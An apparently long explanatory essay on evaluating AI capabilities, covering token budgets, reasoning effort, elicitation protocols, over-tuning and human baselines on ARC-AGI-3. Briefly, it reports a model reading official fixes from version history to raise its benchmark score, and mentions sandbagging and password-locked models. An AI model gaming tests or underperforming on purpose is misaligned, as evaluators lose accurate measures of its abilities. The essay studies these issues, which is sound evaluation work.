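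AISI and the security company Irregular propose looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. That budget is useful to someone buying solutions, but it can give a poor estimate of capability. Model B uses the fewest tokens per success, 3 million, when each attempt is limited to 0.6 million tokens, but at that limit it solves only 20% of the tasks. With a limit of 9 million, it solves 80% and uses 6.4 million tokens per success.

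### When more reasoning doesn't help

A higher token limit lets a model continue, whereas a higher reasoning effort makes it think more on every call, which can lower its score. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, added irrelevant mathematics or code to questions such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, where the answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning, but when it reasoned at length, its score on the version with mathematics fell to between 85% and 90%.

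On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer, but only in a comparison that sorted its answers to the same question by length. Gema and colleagues didn't control length in that comparison, so the model may have written more because it was already going wrong. They also designed these tasks to produce the effect and found little sign of it on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. The models are now old, and the result shows only that the effect is possible, which doesn't establish that it is common.

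Experiments with newer agents more often find that extra reasoning raises the cost without a clear benefit. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level up. At the higher level, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. Each task was run only once per setting, and if the two settings were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time. In a follow-up with four runs per task, such reversals were about as frequent as expected by chance. The evidence for higher costs is much stronger. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high.

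Extra effort can also raise a score because the model finds the answer instead of working it out. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks include each project's version history, which can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra high effort fell from 77% to 59%.

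Other agent tests show the same weak relation between effort and results. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used older models, higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 carry out a particle-physics analysis and scored the result against an expert's. The average score was 36% at the default effort and 38% at the maximum, which cost twice as much. The test ran only three sessions at each level, and default scores ranged from 8% to 89%, so it couldn't have detected even a sizeable difference between the two. Low effort was clearly worse, with no session scoring above 11%.

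Higher token limits don't always help either. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that substantially more tokens barely improved one model's performance on Cybench, and suggests that the model was using them without making progress. AISI found large gains on its own hacking challenges, so even within one field, an evaluator can't know whether a bigger budget will help without testing the particular model and tasks.

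## Elicitation effort and the elicitation gap

Before the final measurement, an evaluator can raise the budget, rewrite the prompt, repair a tool or replace the scaffold. Elicitation effort is the human and machine work that goes into such improvements. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model got and the score it would get under a stated better setup. If $s(B)$ is again the model's success rate in setup $B$, the gap between the setup the evaluator used, $B_0$, and a better one, $B_1$, is

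$$G(B_0,B_1)=s(B_1)-s(B_0).$$

The gap has no value until someone names $B_1$.

### One model, several gaps

Several teams ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a deliberately simple scaffold with two command shells and a file editor. They also give the score of the best public scaffold they knew of for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team's *SWE-Bench Verified Leaderboard* lists the same model with another agent. Anthropic built its own scaffold, with one shell and one editing tool.

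| Setup | Score | Gap from the simple scaffold, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 33.1% | |
| Leaderboard agent | 38.0% | 5 |
| Anthropic's scaffold | 49% | 16 |
| Best public scaffold | 62.2% | 29 |

The gap between the simple scaffold and a better setup is 5, 16 or 29 points, depending on the setup. The gap between Anthropic's scaffold and the best public one is 13 points. The 5-point gap could be chance, since its standard error is about 3 points. The 29-point gap is uncertain because Pimpale and colleagues don't state which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet the best scaffold used. If it was the June 2024 version, which scored 26.9% in their simple scaffold, the gap is 35 points.

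These gaps reflect longer runs and more computation as well as better prompts and tools. Pimpale and colleagues stopped each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Anthropic let the model continue until it finished or filled its context window, and reports that many successful runs took hundreds of turns. The best public scaffolds also typically use more computation per task, and often have separate prompts for finding the fault, writing tests and trying again.

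A small gap may only mean that nobody has tried hard to find a better setup. Pimpale and colleagues used their own scores and public ones to forecast the performance of frontier agents in January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, they forecast 54% with their simple scaffold and 87% with the best available one. On Cybench, the forecasts were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%, which they think is probably because far less work had gone into finding good setups for Cybench. The choice of scaffold also changed when they expected agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified, from January 2028 with the simple scaffold to around March 2026 with the best ones.

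The gap between a model's measured capability and what it could do with the best possible setup is unknown, because nobody can try every setup. *The Elicitation Game*, a study that tested elicitation methods on password-locked models, notes that people have sometimes discovered a model's abilities long after its release. The measured gap can therefore grow after release even if the weights don't change.

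### How to measure effort

Engineering hours are the obvious unit of elicitation effort, but an experienced scaffold builder may achieve more in a day than a beginner does in a month. The number of prompts tried is easy to log and is needed to work out how much of the best score is due to luck, although it counts a moved comma the same as a complete rewrite. Another team can reproduce the computation spent on tuning, but that figure leaves out the thinking behind the choice of what to run.

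Expertise has no natural unit, so AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, instead considers the kinds of people who might misuse a model. They differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, how much they know about the subject and how much computation they have. An evaluator could then match the level of effort to a particular kind of attacker. In early 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy asked researchers to study how to accurately measure the human effort that goes into prompt and scaffold design, and how much each additional unit of effort gains.

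A simple scaffold may have taken a lot of effort to build, and a reader may not be able to tell this from the finished tools. Anthropic describes its scaffold as minimal, but it tested the tool descriptions on many kinds of agentic task, looked for ways the model might misunderstand them, and rewrote them. For example, the model sometimes got file paths wrong after changing directory, so Anthropic made the tool require the full path every time.

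Large gains don't always take much work. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives examples from security tests. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 originally reported success rates of 5% on one kind of memory fault and 24% on another. Google's Project Zero raised these to 100% and 76% with what Petrov and Volkov call straightforward changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking challenges, their own team reached 92% with GPT-4o in five weeks, compared with an earlier published figure of up to 40%. An evaluator would need to record the score and the hours worked after every change to tell whether most of that gain came in the first few days.

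### METR's guidelines

In 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) published elicitation guidelines meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work themselves. METR gives three reasons for wanting such an estimate: people may modify a model after stealing it or downloading its weights, many users will try many prompts, and a developer might have trained the model to fail the particular tasks in the test.

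The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which includes prompting the model and fine-tuning it to follow instructions and use tools. The model also needs a command line, room to reason in writing and some way to handle tasks longer than its context window. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.

The evaluator then runs the agent on a development set, reads the failures and sorts them by whether a little more work would fix them.

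| Kind of failure | Example | On the development set | In the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly all tasks | The scaffold accidentally cuts off part of the task statement | Fix it | Correct it |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff: easy to fix here, but the fix may do harm elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or decide to treat it as spurious | Leave it, or correct it if treated as spurious |

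A model's bad habit counts as spurious if it keeps recurring in the same direction and an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could notice and correct it. Missing knowledge counts as spurious if one piece of text, added to the prompt for every task, would supply it. In the median example, the evaluator could add that each command runs independently, which is useful on every task. But if the model didn't find that the fault affects lists of even length, that would be a real failure.

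The evaluator can stop tuning after fixing every spurious failure and dealing with all the major types of failure. They can also stop after the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. The agent then attempts the test set. METR allows the evaluator to correct a spurious failure there by rerunning the task after a fix, by continuing from the point of failure or by counting the run as a success. The choice can affect the score. Suppose an agent fails 50 of 100 tasks and the evaluator judges 10 failures to be spurious. Counting them as successes gives a score of 60%. If the evaluator reruns them and half succeed, the score is 55%.

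The evaluator should next check for signs of trouble. Low success on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, while scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task suggest a faulty task or an unstable agent. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluator fitted the setup too closely to the development tasks. The evaluator should also apply the whole procedure to a well-known model to see whether the result is plausible. A harder check is to apply it to a password-locked model, which should score the same with and without the lock.

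Finally, the evaluators write a report in which they explain every imperfect run on the test set and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, METR would then have another team try to do so.

METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way. It had not confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure are distinct or respond to further work as expected, and it calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Whether a failure counts as real or spurious also depends on the available technology. METR listed difficulty fitting all the necessary information from a long task into the context window as a real failure. Now that a provider offers retained reasoning and context compaction, the settings that helped GPT-6 Astra so much on ARC-AGI-3, an evaluator could reasonably treat some of these memory failures as spurious.

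### Later protocols

AISI developed its protocol as a checklist for its own teams, covering how to choose a baseline, run a pilot, keep test data out of the tuning, fix egregious failures and try the full range of prompting techniques. Researchers also report changes that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the work as norms that are still developing. It cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would, although that figure also depends on which setups the researchers compared.

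The most recent protocol is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The document formally excludes agentic tests, but the network says that its practices apply to many of them. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% for tuning the setup, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. The evaluator also records each change to the setup, the reason for it, and its effect on the results.

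The International Network doesn't let evaluators use the final tasks until tuning is complete, whereas METR allows corrections during the final test. METR's approach makes sense when the danger is underestimating a model. METR warns evaluators not to use their discretion to lower the score, and regards a significantly lower score after exclusions or reruns as evidence of gaming. But corrections that mostly raise scores would make a comparison unfair if the evaluator examined one model's failures more generously than another's.

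### Two open competitions

Evaluators can also get outsiders to work on elicitation. AISI offered a bounty for new tests and scaffolds in November 2024. In March 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, opened two hacking competitions to AI agents. In each challenge, teams had to exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden string of text.

The first, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, all of which contestants could solve on their own machines. Petrov and Volkov set the difficulty so that Palisade's React&Plan agent would solve about half, and offered $7,500 in prizes. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20, and the other three solved 18, 14 and 14. The best agent came 20th, in the top 5% of registered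 teams and the top 13% of those that solved at least one challenge. The agents were about as fast as the best human teams.

The second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, was much larger and more varied, with 62 challenges and 8,129 human teams. The best AI agent solved 20 challenges and came 859th. Petrov and Volkov describe this as the top 10%, although it is closer to 11%. More than half of the teams solved nothing, and among the 3,994 that solved at least one challenge, the agent was in the top 21% or 22%. The results also suggest that the agents' time horizon was roughly one hour of work by a median participant.

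Entrants put very different amounts of effort into their agents.

| Agent | Preparation | AI vs. Humans, out of 20 | Cyber Apocalypse, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours on its own scaffold | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours of adapting existing scaffolds | 19 | Did not enter |
| Palisade Claude Code | Existing scaffold with a prompt for hacking challenges | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade React&Plan | Scaffold from the InterCode-CTF project | 14 | 2 |

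In the first competition, 17 hours of work produced the same score as 500. But there were only 20 challenges and the scores were close to the maximum, so the extra work could hardly have shown a benefit. In the second competition, CAI solved four times as many challenges as Claude Code. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade's agents weren't designed to interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. Some of CAI's 500 hours may have gone into features that the first competition never needed. The agents may also have used different models, so the comparison is rough in any case.

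Petrov and Volkov conclude that open competitions are a promising and inexpensive complement to elicitation by a single team. But the $7,500 prize fund doesn't cover the real cost. CAI and Imperturbable alone reported about 517 hours of work, so the entire fund would have paid them less than $15 an hour, and most of CAI's work probably served other purposes too. The supply of effort was also unpredictable. Palisade invited nine security start-ups and none accepted, but the maker of CAI asked to join without being invited.

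A competition is a good way to show that a better setup exists. It is less useful for measuring the average effect of effort, because the best of several entries is partly the result of luck, and many people may have tried and dropped out without reporting their hours.

### When tuning improves only the score

Over-tuning means fitting the setup to the development tasks so closely that the improvement doesn't carry over to other tasks. Luck adds some apparent improvement too, as in the earlier example of the best of ten system prompts. If 20 prompts are equally good, each with a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tries each one on 100 tasks, a single score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the best prompt will score about

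$$50+1.87\times 5\approx 59\%.$$

The table shows how this figure changes with the number of prompts and tasks.

| Prompts tried | Expected best score, 100 tasks | Expected best score, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 53% |
| 20 | 59% | 54% |
| 100 | 63% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 57% |

These figures assume that the prompts' errors are independent, as they would be if the evaluator drew new tasks for each prompt. In practice, evaluators usually test every prompt on the same tasks, which makes the effect smaller. If those tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and no prompt gains an advantage. What remains is the variation between runs on the same task. Let $p_i$ be the chance of solving task $i$, the same for every prompt, and let $n$ be the number of tasks. The best of 20 scores then exceeds the average by about

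$$1.87\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Mean}_i[p_i(1-p_i)]}{n}}.$$

If the model's chances of solving the 100 tasks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the excess is 7.6 points, so the best prompt scores about 58% instead of 59%. If the model always solves 40 of the tasks, never solves another 40 and has an even chance on each of the last 20, the excess is 4.2 points and the best prompt scores about 54%.

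Repeating every run would reduce this excess but wouldn't remove all over-tuning. Two prompts can be equally good overall while each helps with different tasks. The one that suits the development tasks will score higher on them however often the evaluator repeats the runs.

The usual remedy is to choose the setup on the development set and then measure it once on held-out tasks, which played no part in the choice. With 20 equally good prompts, the winner's expected score drops from 59% on the development set to 50% on the held-out tasks. METR did something similar for the shortest tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its first time-horizon study. The task writers didn't see how models performed, and the researchers developed the prompt, which included solved examples, on a separate set of tasks.

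The winning prompt is as good as the other 19, so the drop from 59% to 50% doesn't mean that tuning did harm. METR suggests checking whether tuning has made the agent worse by also testing a version that is less closely fitted to the development set. If that version does better on the test set, the tuning was harmful.

Scoring the model only on held-back tasks makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator with 100 tasks keeps 30 for the final test and the model solves half of them, the standard error is 9 points and the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 68%, which is too wide to detect most improvements from better prompts. The International Network adds that its percentages are only a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of tasks available for tuning is usually what matters. With thousands of tasks, an evaluator could tune on a small share and keep the rest. The evaluator can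 also use the final set only once. If they look at the result, change the prompt and test again, those tasks have become part of the development set.

A held-out test can't show that a setup is fitted to the whole benchmark, because the held-out tasks come from the same source as the development tasks. Pimpale and colleagues gave their agent a five-step method for SWE-bench Verified: find the faulty files, fix the bug, write a new test, run the tests and submit. If that method helps, it should help about equally on any random sample of the benchmark. It would be little use on the hacking challenges in Cybench, for which they used no special prompt.

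### Whose skill does the score measure?

If an expert writes a method into the prompt, the score reflects the expert's knowledge as well as the model's ability. The person behind Imperturbable described three main changes to the prompts. One stopped the model from guessing the hidden text from its likely meaning, and another made it inspect the challenge carefully before choosing a strategy. These two changes correct general habits and reveal little about how to solve a challenge. The third recommended tools that were easier for the model to use, and choosing them requires knowledge of both hacking and language models.

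An evaluator can measure how much the expert contributed by running the same model with and without the expert's method. Suppose the model solves 40% of the tasks with a plain prompt and 60% with the expert's prompt. The 60% is the better estimate of what the model could do for an expert, or for anyone with a copy of the prompt, while the 40% is better evidence of whether the model can find a suitable method by itself. For a safety test, an evaluator might reasonably use the higher figure even when the likely attackers are beginners, because beginners can easily copy a published prompt.

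METR's rule about missing knowledge reasonably limits how specific the expert's advice may be, since it allows the evaluator to give general advice on every task but not hints for a particular one. The rule is harder to apply to a narrow benchmark, where advice that fits every task may still contain most of the method for solving them.

### Leaving the tuning to a program

Automated optimisation could make elicitation effort easier to repeat. The International Network mentions using a language model to improve prompts as an alternative to manual work. Typically, a program runs the agent on the development tasks and passes the failed runs to a language model, which suggests a new prompt. The program tests the new prompt, keeps it if the score rises, and repeats the process until the budget is used up. The same loop can improve a scaffold by revising its code instead of a prompt.

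An evaluator who uses a model to search for prompts can state the elicitation effort exactly, by giving the starting prompt, the model that wrote the revisions, the number of candidates and the tokens used. Another team can then repeat the search or apply it to a different model. An engineer's effort is much harder to repeat, because the engineer learns from the first model and brings that experience to the second. Even an identical search doesn't guarantee equal elicitation, since the starting prompt or the style of the revisions may suit one model better.

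The cost of the search depends mostly on the length of the tasks. Testing 100 candidates on 70 tasks takes 7,000 runs. The agent on the *SWE-Bench Verified Leaderboard* cost $67.09 for the whole benchmark, or about 13 cents per task. At that rate, the search would cost about $940. At $10 per run, roughly the average cost of AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens, the same search would cost $70,000. Evaluators of long tasks will therefore be tempted to use fewer development tasks, which makes over-tuning worse.

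A program can also try far more prompts than a person can. With 1,000 equally good candidates and 100 tasks, the best would score about 66% by luck if their errors were independent. A language model that reads the failed runs may also put what it learns about particular tasks into the prompt. After seeing the median function fail, it might add "always test lists of even length". This would raise the score on that task in every later round, so testing on new tasks would expose the problem but repeating the runs wouldn't. The search program should therefore have no access to the held-out tasks or their scores.

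A stronger model will probably write better prompts, so the result also depends on the skill of the model doing the tuning. One of the seven RE-Bench tasks tests this skill. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the task as writing prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve competition programming problems in Rust. The agent's score is the percentage of 175 held-out problems that GPT-3.5 then solves. Since every agent uses GPT-3.5, differences between their scores reflect how well each agent elicits GPT-3.5's performance.

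## Comparing models with people

Benchmarks often report a human score alongside the models' scores, and readers use it to judge whether a model has reached human level. The human score also depends on how the test is set up. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* defends its comparison by stating that people and models got the same "system prompt", learned which actions were available, and didn't know that the games were an ARC Prize test. It concludes that neither side had an informational advantage.

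A comparison between people and models can be unfair even when both get the same prompt. The wording may give them different information, and either group may not know what counts as success or may be unable to use the interface.

### What psychologists learned from infants and chimpanzees

Psychologists were comparing very different minds long before language models existed. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't know objects fall or only that they have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore showed babies objects that rested on a surface or floated in the air, and the babies looked longer at the floating ones. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this example to argue for "species-fair" comparisons, in which limitations unrelated to the ability being tested don't affect success.

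Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. His failure to learn grammar is better evidence of a missing ability than a chimpanzee's failure to speak.

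According to Firestone, researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, an image classifier may label a pattern of noise as a crossword puzzle, which seems less bizarre given that it has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the classifier more often than they would have by chance.

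In another of Firestone's examples, testing people and models on identical material created an apparent difference between them. People's accuracy at recognising an object from a piece of a photograph collapsed once the piece became too small, while the accuracy of image classifiers on the same pieces fell gradually. This suggested that the classifiers had a different kind of vision. But the researchers had selected the pieces to suit people, and when pieces were selected to suit the classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy collapsed too.

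### The same words can carry different information

Some comparisons give people more preparation than models. Lampinen (2022), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, re-examined a study in which people seemed to handle sentences with clauses inside clauses better than language models did. The people had received instructions and training, while the models had seen only the test sentences. With a simple prompt that contained much less than the people's training, large models consistently outperformed the people. The reanalysis also suggested that the people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first, so practice may have mattered for both.

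*ARC-AGI-3* uses the same wording for people and models, but part of it is useful only to a model. The prompt tells the player to win and to reply with an action, and adds that the entire reply will carry over to the next turn. This last statement explains how a model's memory works, and people don't need it because they remember the previous turn anyway.

Training can also give a model information that the prompt leaves out. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on the earlier ARC-AGI-2, which represents coloured grids as numbers, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark's name nor which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still matched the numbers to the right colours. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that the model was trained on ARC data. Withholding a test's name may therefore hide the test's identity less well from a model than from a member of the public.

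People also bring knowledge from outside the test. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and compared them with published runs by models in elaborate scaffolds. Analogies to things outside the game, such as a teleport pipe from the Mario games, appeared in 26% of the people's completed games and 22% of the models'. People recognised 4% of the games' mechanisms before seeing them operate, and the models recognised between 7% and 11%. These figures don't suggest that prior knowledge mainly helps people. But people don't say everything they think, and the models may have been trained on the games, which are public.

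### What each player is trying to achieve

The prompt gives winning as the goal, but the score also depends on how many actions the player takes. OpenAI notes that models aren't told how they will be scored and can't see their score as they play. If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, a player who spends 10 extra actions checking a rule and finishes in 30 gets only 44% for that level, even though the check was sensible for anyone whose only goal was to win.

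ARC Prize doesn't report telling people about the scoring rule either, though it paid them $5 for every game they finished. Some evidently tried to save actions, resetting a level after finding the solution so that they could complete it more efficiently. People and models may therefore have had different aims despite the shared prompt. Telling both that fewer actions earn a higher score would remove this doubt without revealing anything about the games.

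### A game as a table of numbers

A person given an ARC-AGI-3 game in roughly the form a model receives would get a printed table after every move, with 64 rows and 64 columns of numbers that each stand for a colour. If a square of nine cells moved one cell to the right, six of the 4,096 numbers would change, and the person would have to find them. At three numbers a second, reading one table would take about 23 minutes, which is longer than the 20 minutes or so in which ARC Prize asked people to finish a whole game.

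The table contains all the information in the picture, but most people would do much worse with it, for reasons unrelated to exploring or planning. A low score from a model that reads the games as text may have a similar cause. But the thought experiment doesn't show that a model is equally disadvantaged, since models process long texts far faster than people do.

ARC Prize argues that the text format isn't what limits frontier models, because Claude Opus 4.6 improved greatly on one game with Duke University's scaffold even though the format stayed the same. But that scaffold let the model run programs on its record of earlier frames, and a program can easily find six changed numbers. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score without tools is better evidence that a model can handle the text format, though it doesn't show that weaker models can.

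An interface can also keep people from taking the action they intended. Liu and colleagues confirmed 136 cases of this, such as a click just outside a button. That is about one in every 1,000 actions, too few to affect a comparison much.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) measured how "task demands" affect models. They use the term for features of a test that add difficulty unrelated to the ability it should measure. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems adds a demand for reading, while using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

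Researchers tested 13 open base models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, on analogies, trick questions, word prediction and grammar. They used a more demanding and a less demanding method for each. In the more demanding grammar test, the model had to answer which of two sentences was more grammatical. In the less demanding one, the researchers checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability, so it didn't have to understand a question.

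The more demanding method generally gave lower scores, and the drop tended to be larger for smaller models. This relationship with model size was statistically significant for every ability except trick questions. Hu and Frank also followed one model through its training and found that the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier.

These were small models by current standards, and the experiment didn't include people. But if weaker models lose more points to the same obstacle, an evaluator can't correct a comparison with people by adding the same number of points to every model's score. The correction would depend on both the model and the test.

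### People need elicitation too

A human baseline depends on who took part, what they knew, whether they could practise, which tools and how much time they had, how they were paid, and how the evaluator handled the results of those who gave up. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 published baselines against a checklist and found shortcomings in the methods. It argues that baselines must be more rigorous and better documented to support meaningful comparisons.

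"Human performance" can mean several things even within one paper. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a scaffold for visual tasks, uses human references from three benchmarks. For ARC-AGI-3, the reference is a middle-ranking player among those who completed each level. For AI GameStore, it is the median score of everyone who played a game, from among 106 people recruited online. For Baby Vision, it is the average accuracy of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree.

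A model looks better when the human baseline is weak. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) describes a comparison of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions with physicians' answers on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers and 22% of the physicians' good or very good. A physician answering a stranger on a public forum has little reason to write a long, careful reply, so the result is weak evidence about what physicians could write if they had time and were paid.

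The opposite mistake is to compare a model with an idealised person. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. It observes that researchers are sceptical about the performance of artificial systems but seldom as sceptical about human performance.

Even two studies of the same ARC-AGI-3 games tested people under very different conditions.

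| Condition | ARC Prize | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 500 members of the public in San Francisco | 64 people recruited online |
| Preparation | No instructions specific to a game | A tutorial on the controls, then a practice game |
| Time for each game | A prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a cutoff at 30 | Up to 60 minutes |
| Pay | A fixed fee plus $5 for each completed game | Payment for time, including extra time |
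| Results used | For the baseline, players who completed the level | Completed games only |

In Liu and colleagues' study, only people who finished the practice game within 10 minutes went on to the main part. This was reasonable because the researchers wanted to know how successful players learn. But an evaluator who used their data as a human baseline would find that people finish every game.

How much experience people should have depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize wants to measure learning, so it counts only a person's first run at a game. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that ARC Prize wouldn't use data from online players for scoring, since someone might have played anonymously before logging in. For a test of professional work, people new to the work would be the wrong comparison.

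People also get tired. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that researchers can give an algorithm many trials without worrying about fatigue. ARC Prize's participants attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, so some of their failures may have come from tiredness.

### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize says its participants were about 500 members of the public, and that it paid them $115 per 90-minute session plus $5 per completed game. The numbers vary slightly between its documents. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 people and fees of $115 to $140, while the post announcing the data release reports 458 people and about $130.

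The bonus gave people a reason to finish games, but also to abandon hard ones. Suppose a player thinks 20 more minutes on a difficult game would give a 20% chance of finishing it, for an expected bonus of $1. A new game with a 60% chance of success in eight minutes is worth $3. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* makes this criticism of the previous benchmark, which used a similar payment scheme. On ARC-AGI-3, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, so most people who failed stopped long before the time limit. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort. This removed the clearest cases of the problem, but also some failures from the human record.

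The baseline for each level comes only from the people who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best of them, then changed to the median because one lucky run could have too much influence. Its September post on Astra refers only to the median action count, while *ARC-AGI-3*, *VISTA* and the ARC Prize scoring guide specify the upper median, which is the higher of the two middle values when the number of finishers is even.

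Suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, in 10, 12, 20 and 40 actions. The table shows how the baseline affects the score of a model that needs 20 actions.

| Baseline rule | Baseline | Model's score for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best finisher | 12 actions | 36% |
| Ordinary median of finishers | 16 actions | 64% |
| Upper median of finishers | 20 actions | 100% |

Under the current rule, this model gets 100% for matching the third-best of ten people. Six people didn't finish, so the typical participant scored zero. If no one could score more than 100% on the level, the ten people would average about 33%. (The actual rule gives some extra credit for beating the baseline, which would raise their average slightly.)

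In the published data for the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten people who played one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another, and in 15 of the 25 games most players didn't finish. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games is still correct, because it means that at least two people finished each game, not that any one person finished them all.

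OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The estimate is plausible given the 42% completion rate, because people also earned credit for levels they completed in games they didn't finish. But OpenAI doesn't show its calculation, and a lower human average makes its models look better. A forum commenter, momom2, used the paper's graphs to make a much rougher estimate of 40% to 80%.

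If 48% is about right for the average tester, whether GPT-5.6 Sol did better or worse depends on the setup. On the same public games, it scored 13% in the official scaffold, 38% with OpenAI's two settings and about 90% in Rodionov's scaffold, which included tools that the human players didn't have. GPT-6 Astra's result is less ambiguous. With its provider's memory settings, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it beat both the typical participant and the typical player who finished.

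People also had more freedom to recover from a bad start. They had a time limit but no stated limit on actions, whereas official runs stop a model when it reaches five times the human baseline for actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the effect on scores as negligible. But a model that is stopped on level 2 can't attempt the later levels, which carry more weight, while a person who was equally slow on level 2 could go on to do well.

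ARC Prize's selection of games may also make people look slightly better than they are. It kept a game only if at least two of about ten people finished it. A game with a true completion rate of 10% still has a 26% chance of passing that test with ten people. A game that passes this way will seem easier than it is, and a new group of ten would probably do worse. Choosing the best of several prompts and reporting its score without retesting it creates the same problem.

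Two human figures for ARC-AGI-2 were even further apart, according to the forum post on that benchmark. The leaderboard listed a human panel at 100% because at least two people had solved at least part of every task. On the tasks that ARC Prize used to score models, an average of 4.8 out of 9 or 10 people had succeeded, so the average person scored about 53% or less. GPT-5.2's score of 52.9% was therefore far below human level by the first figure and close to it by the second. The human figure of 98% for ARC-AGI-1 was of a third kind, the score of one person who attempted every task.

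### Human time as a ruler

METR's time horizon uses people to measure the length of tasks instead of comparing a model with a single human score. In its first study, METR timed skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task, $t$, is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. (This mean gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does.)

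METR then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. It can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}.$$

The parameter $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because the probability is one half when $t=h$. The parameter $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 4 hours and $\beta$ is 0.7, the model completes 50% of four-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is about one hour. These hours measure how long the tasks take people, and the model may take much less or much more time.

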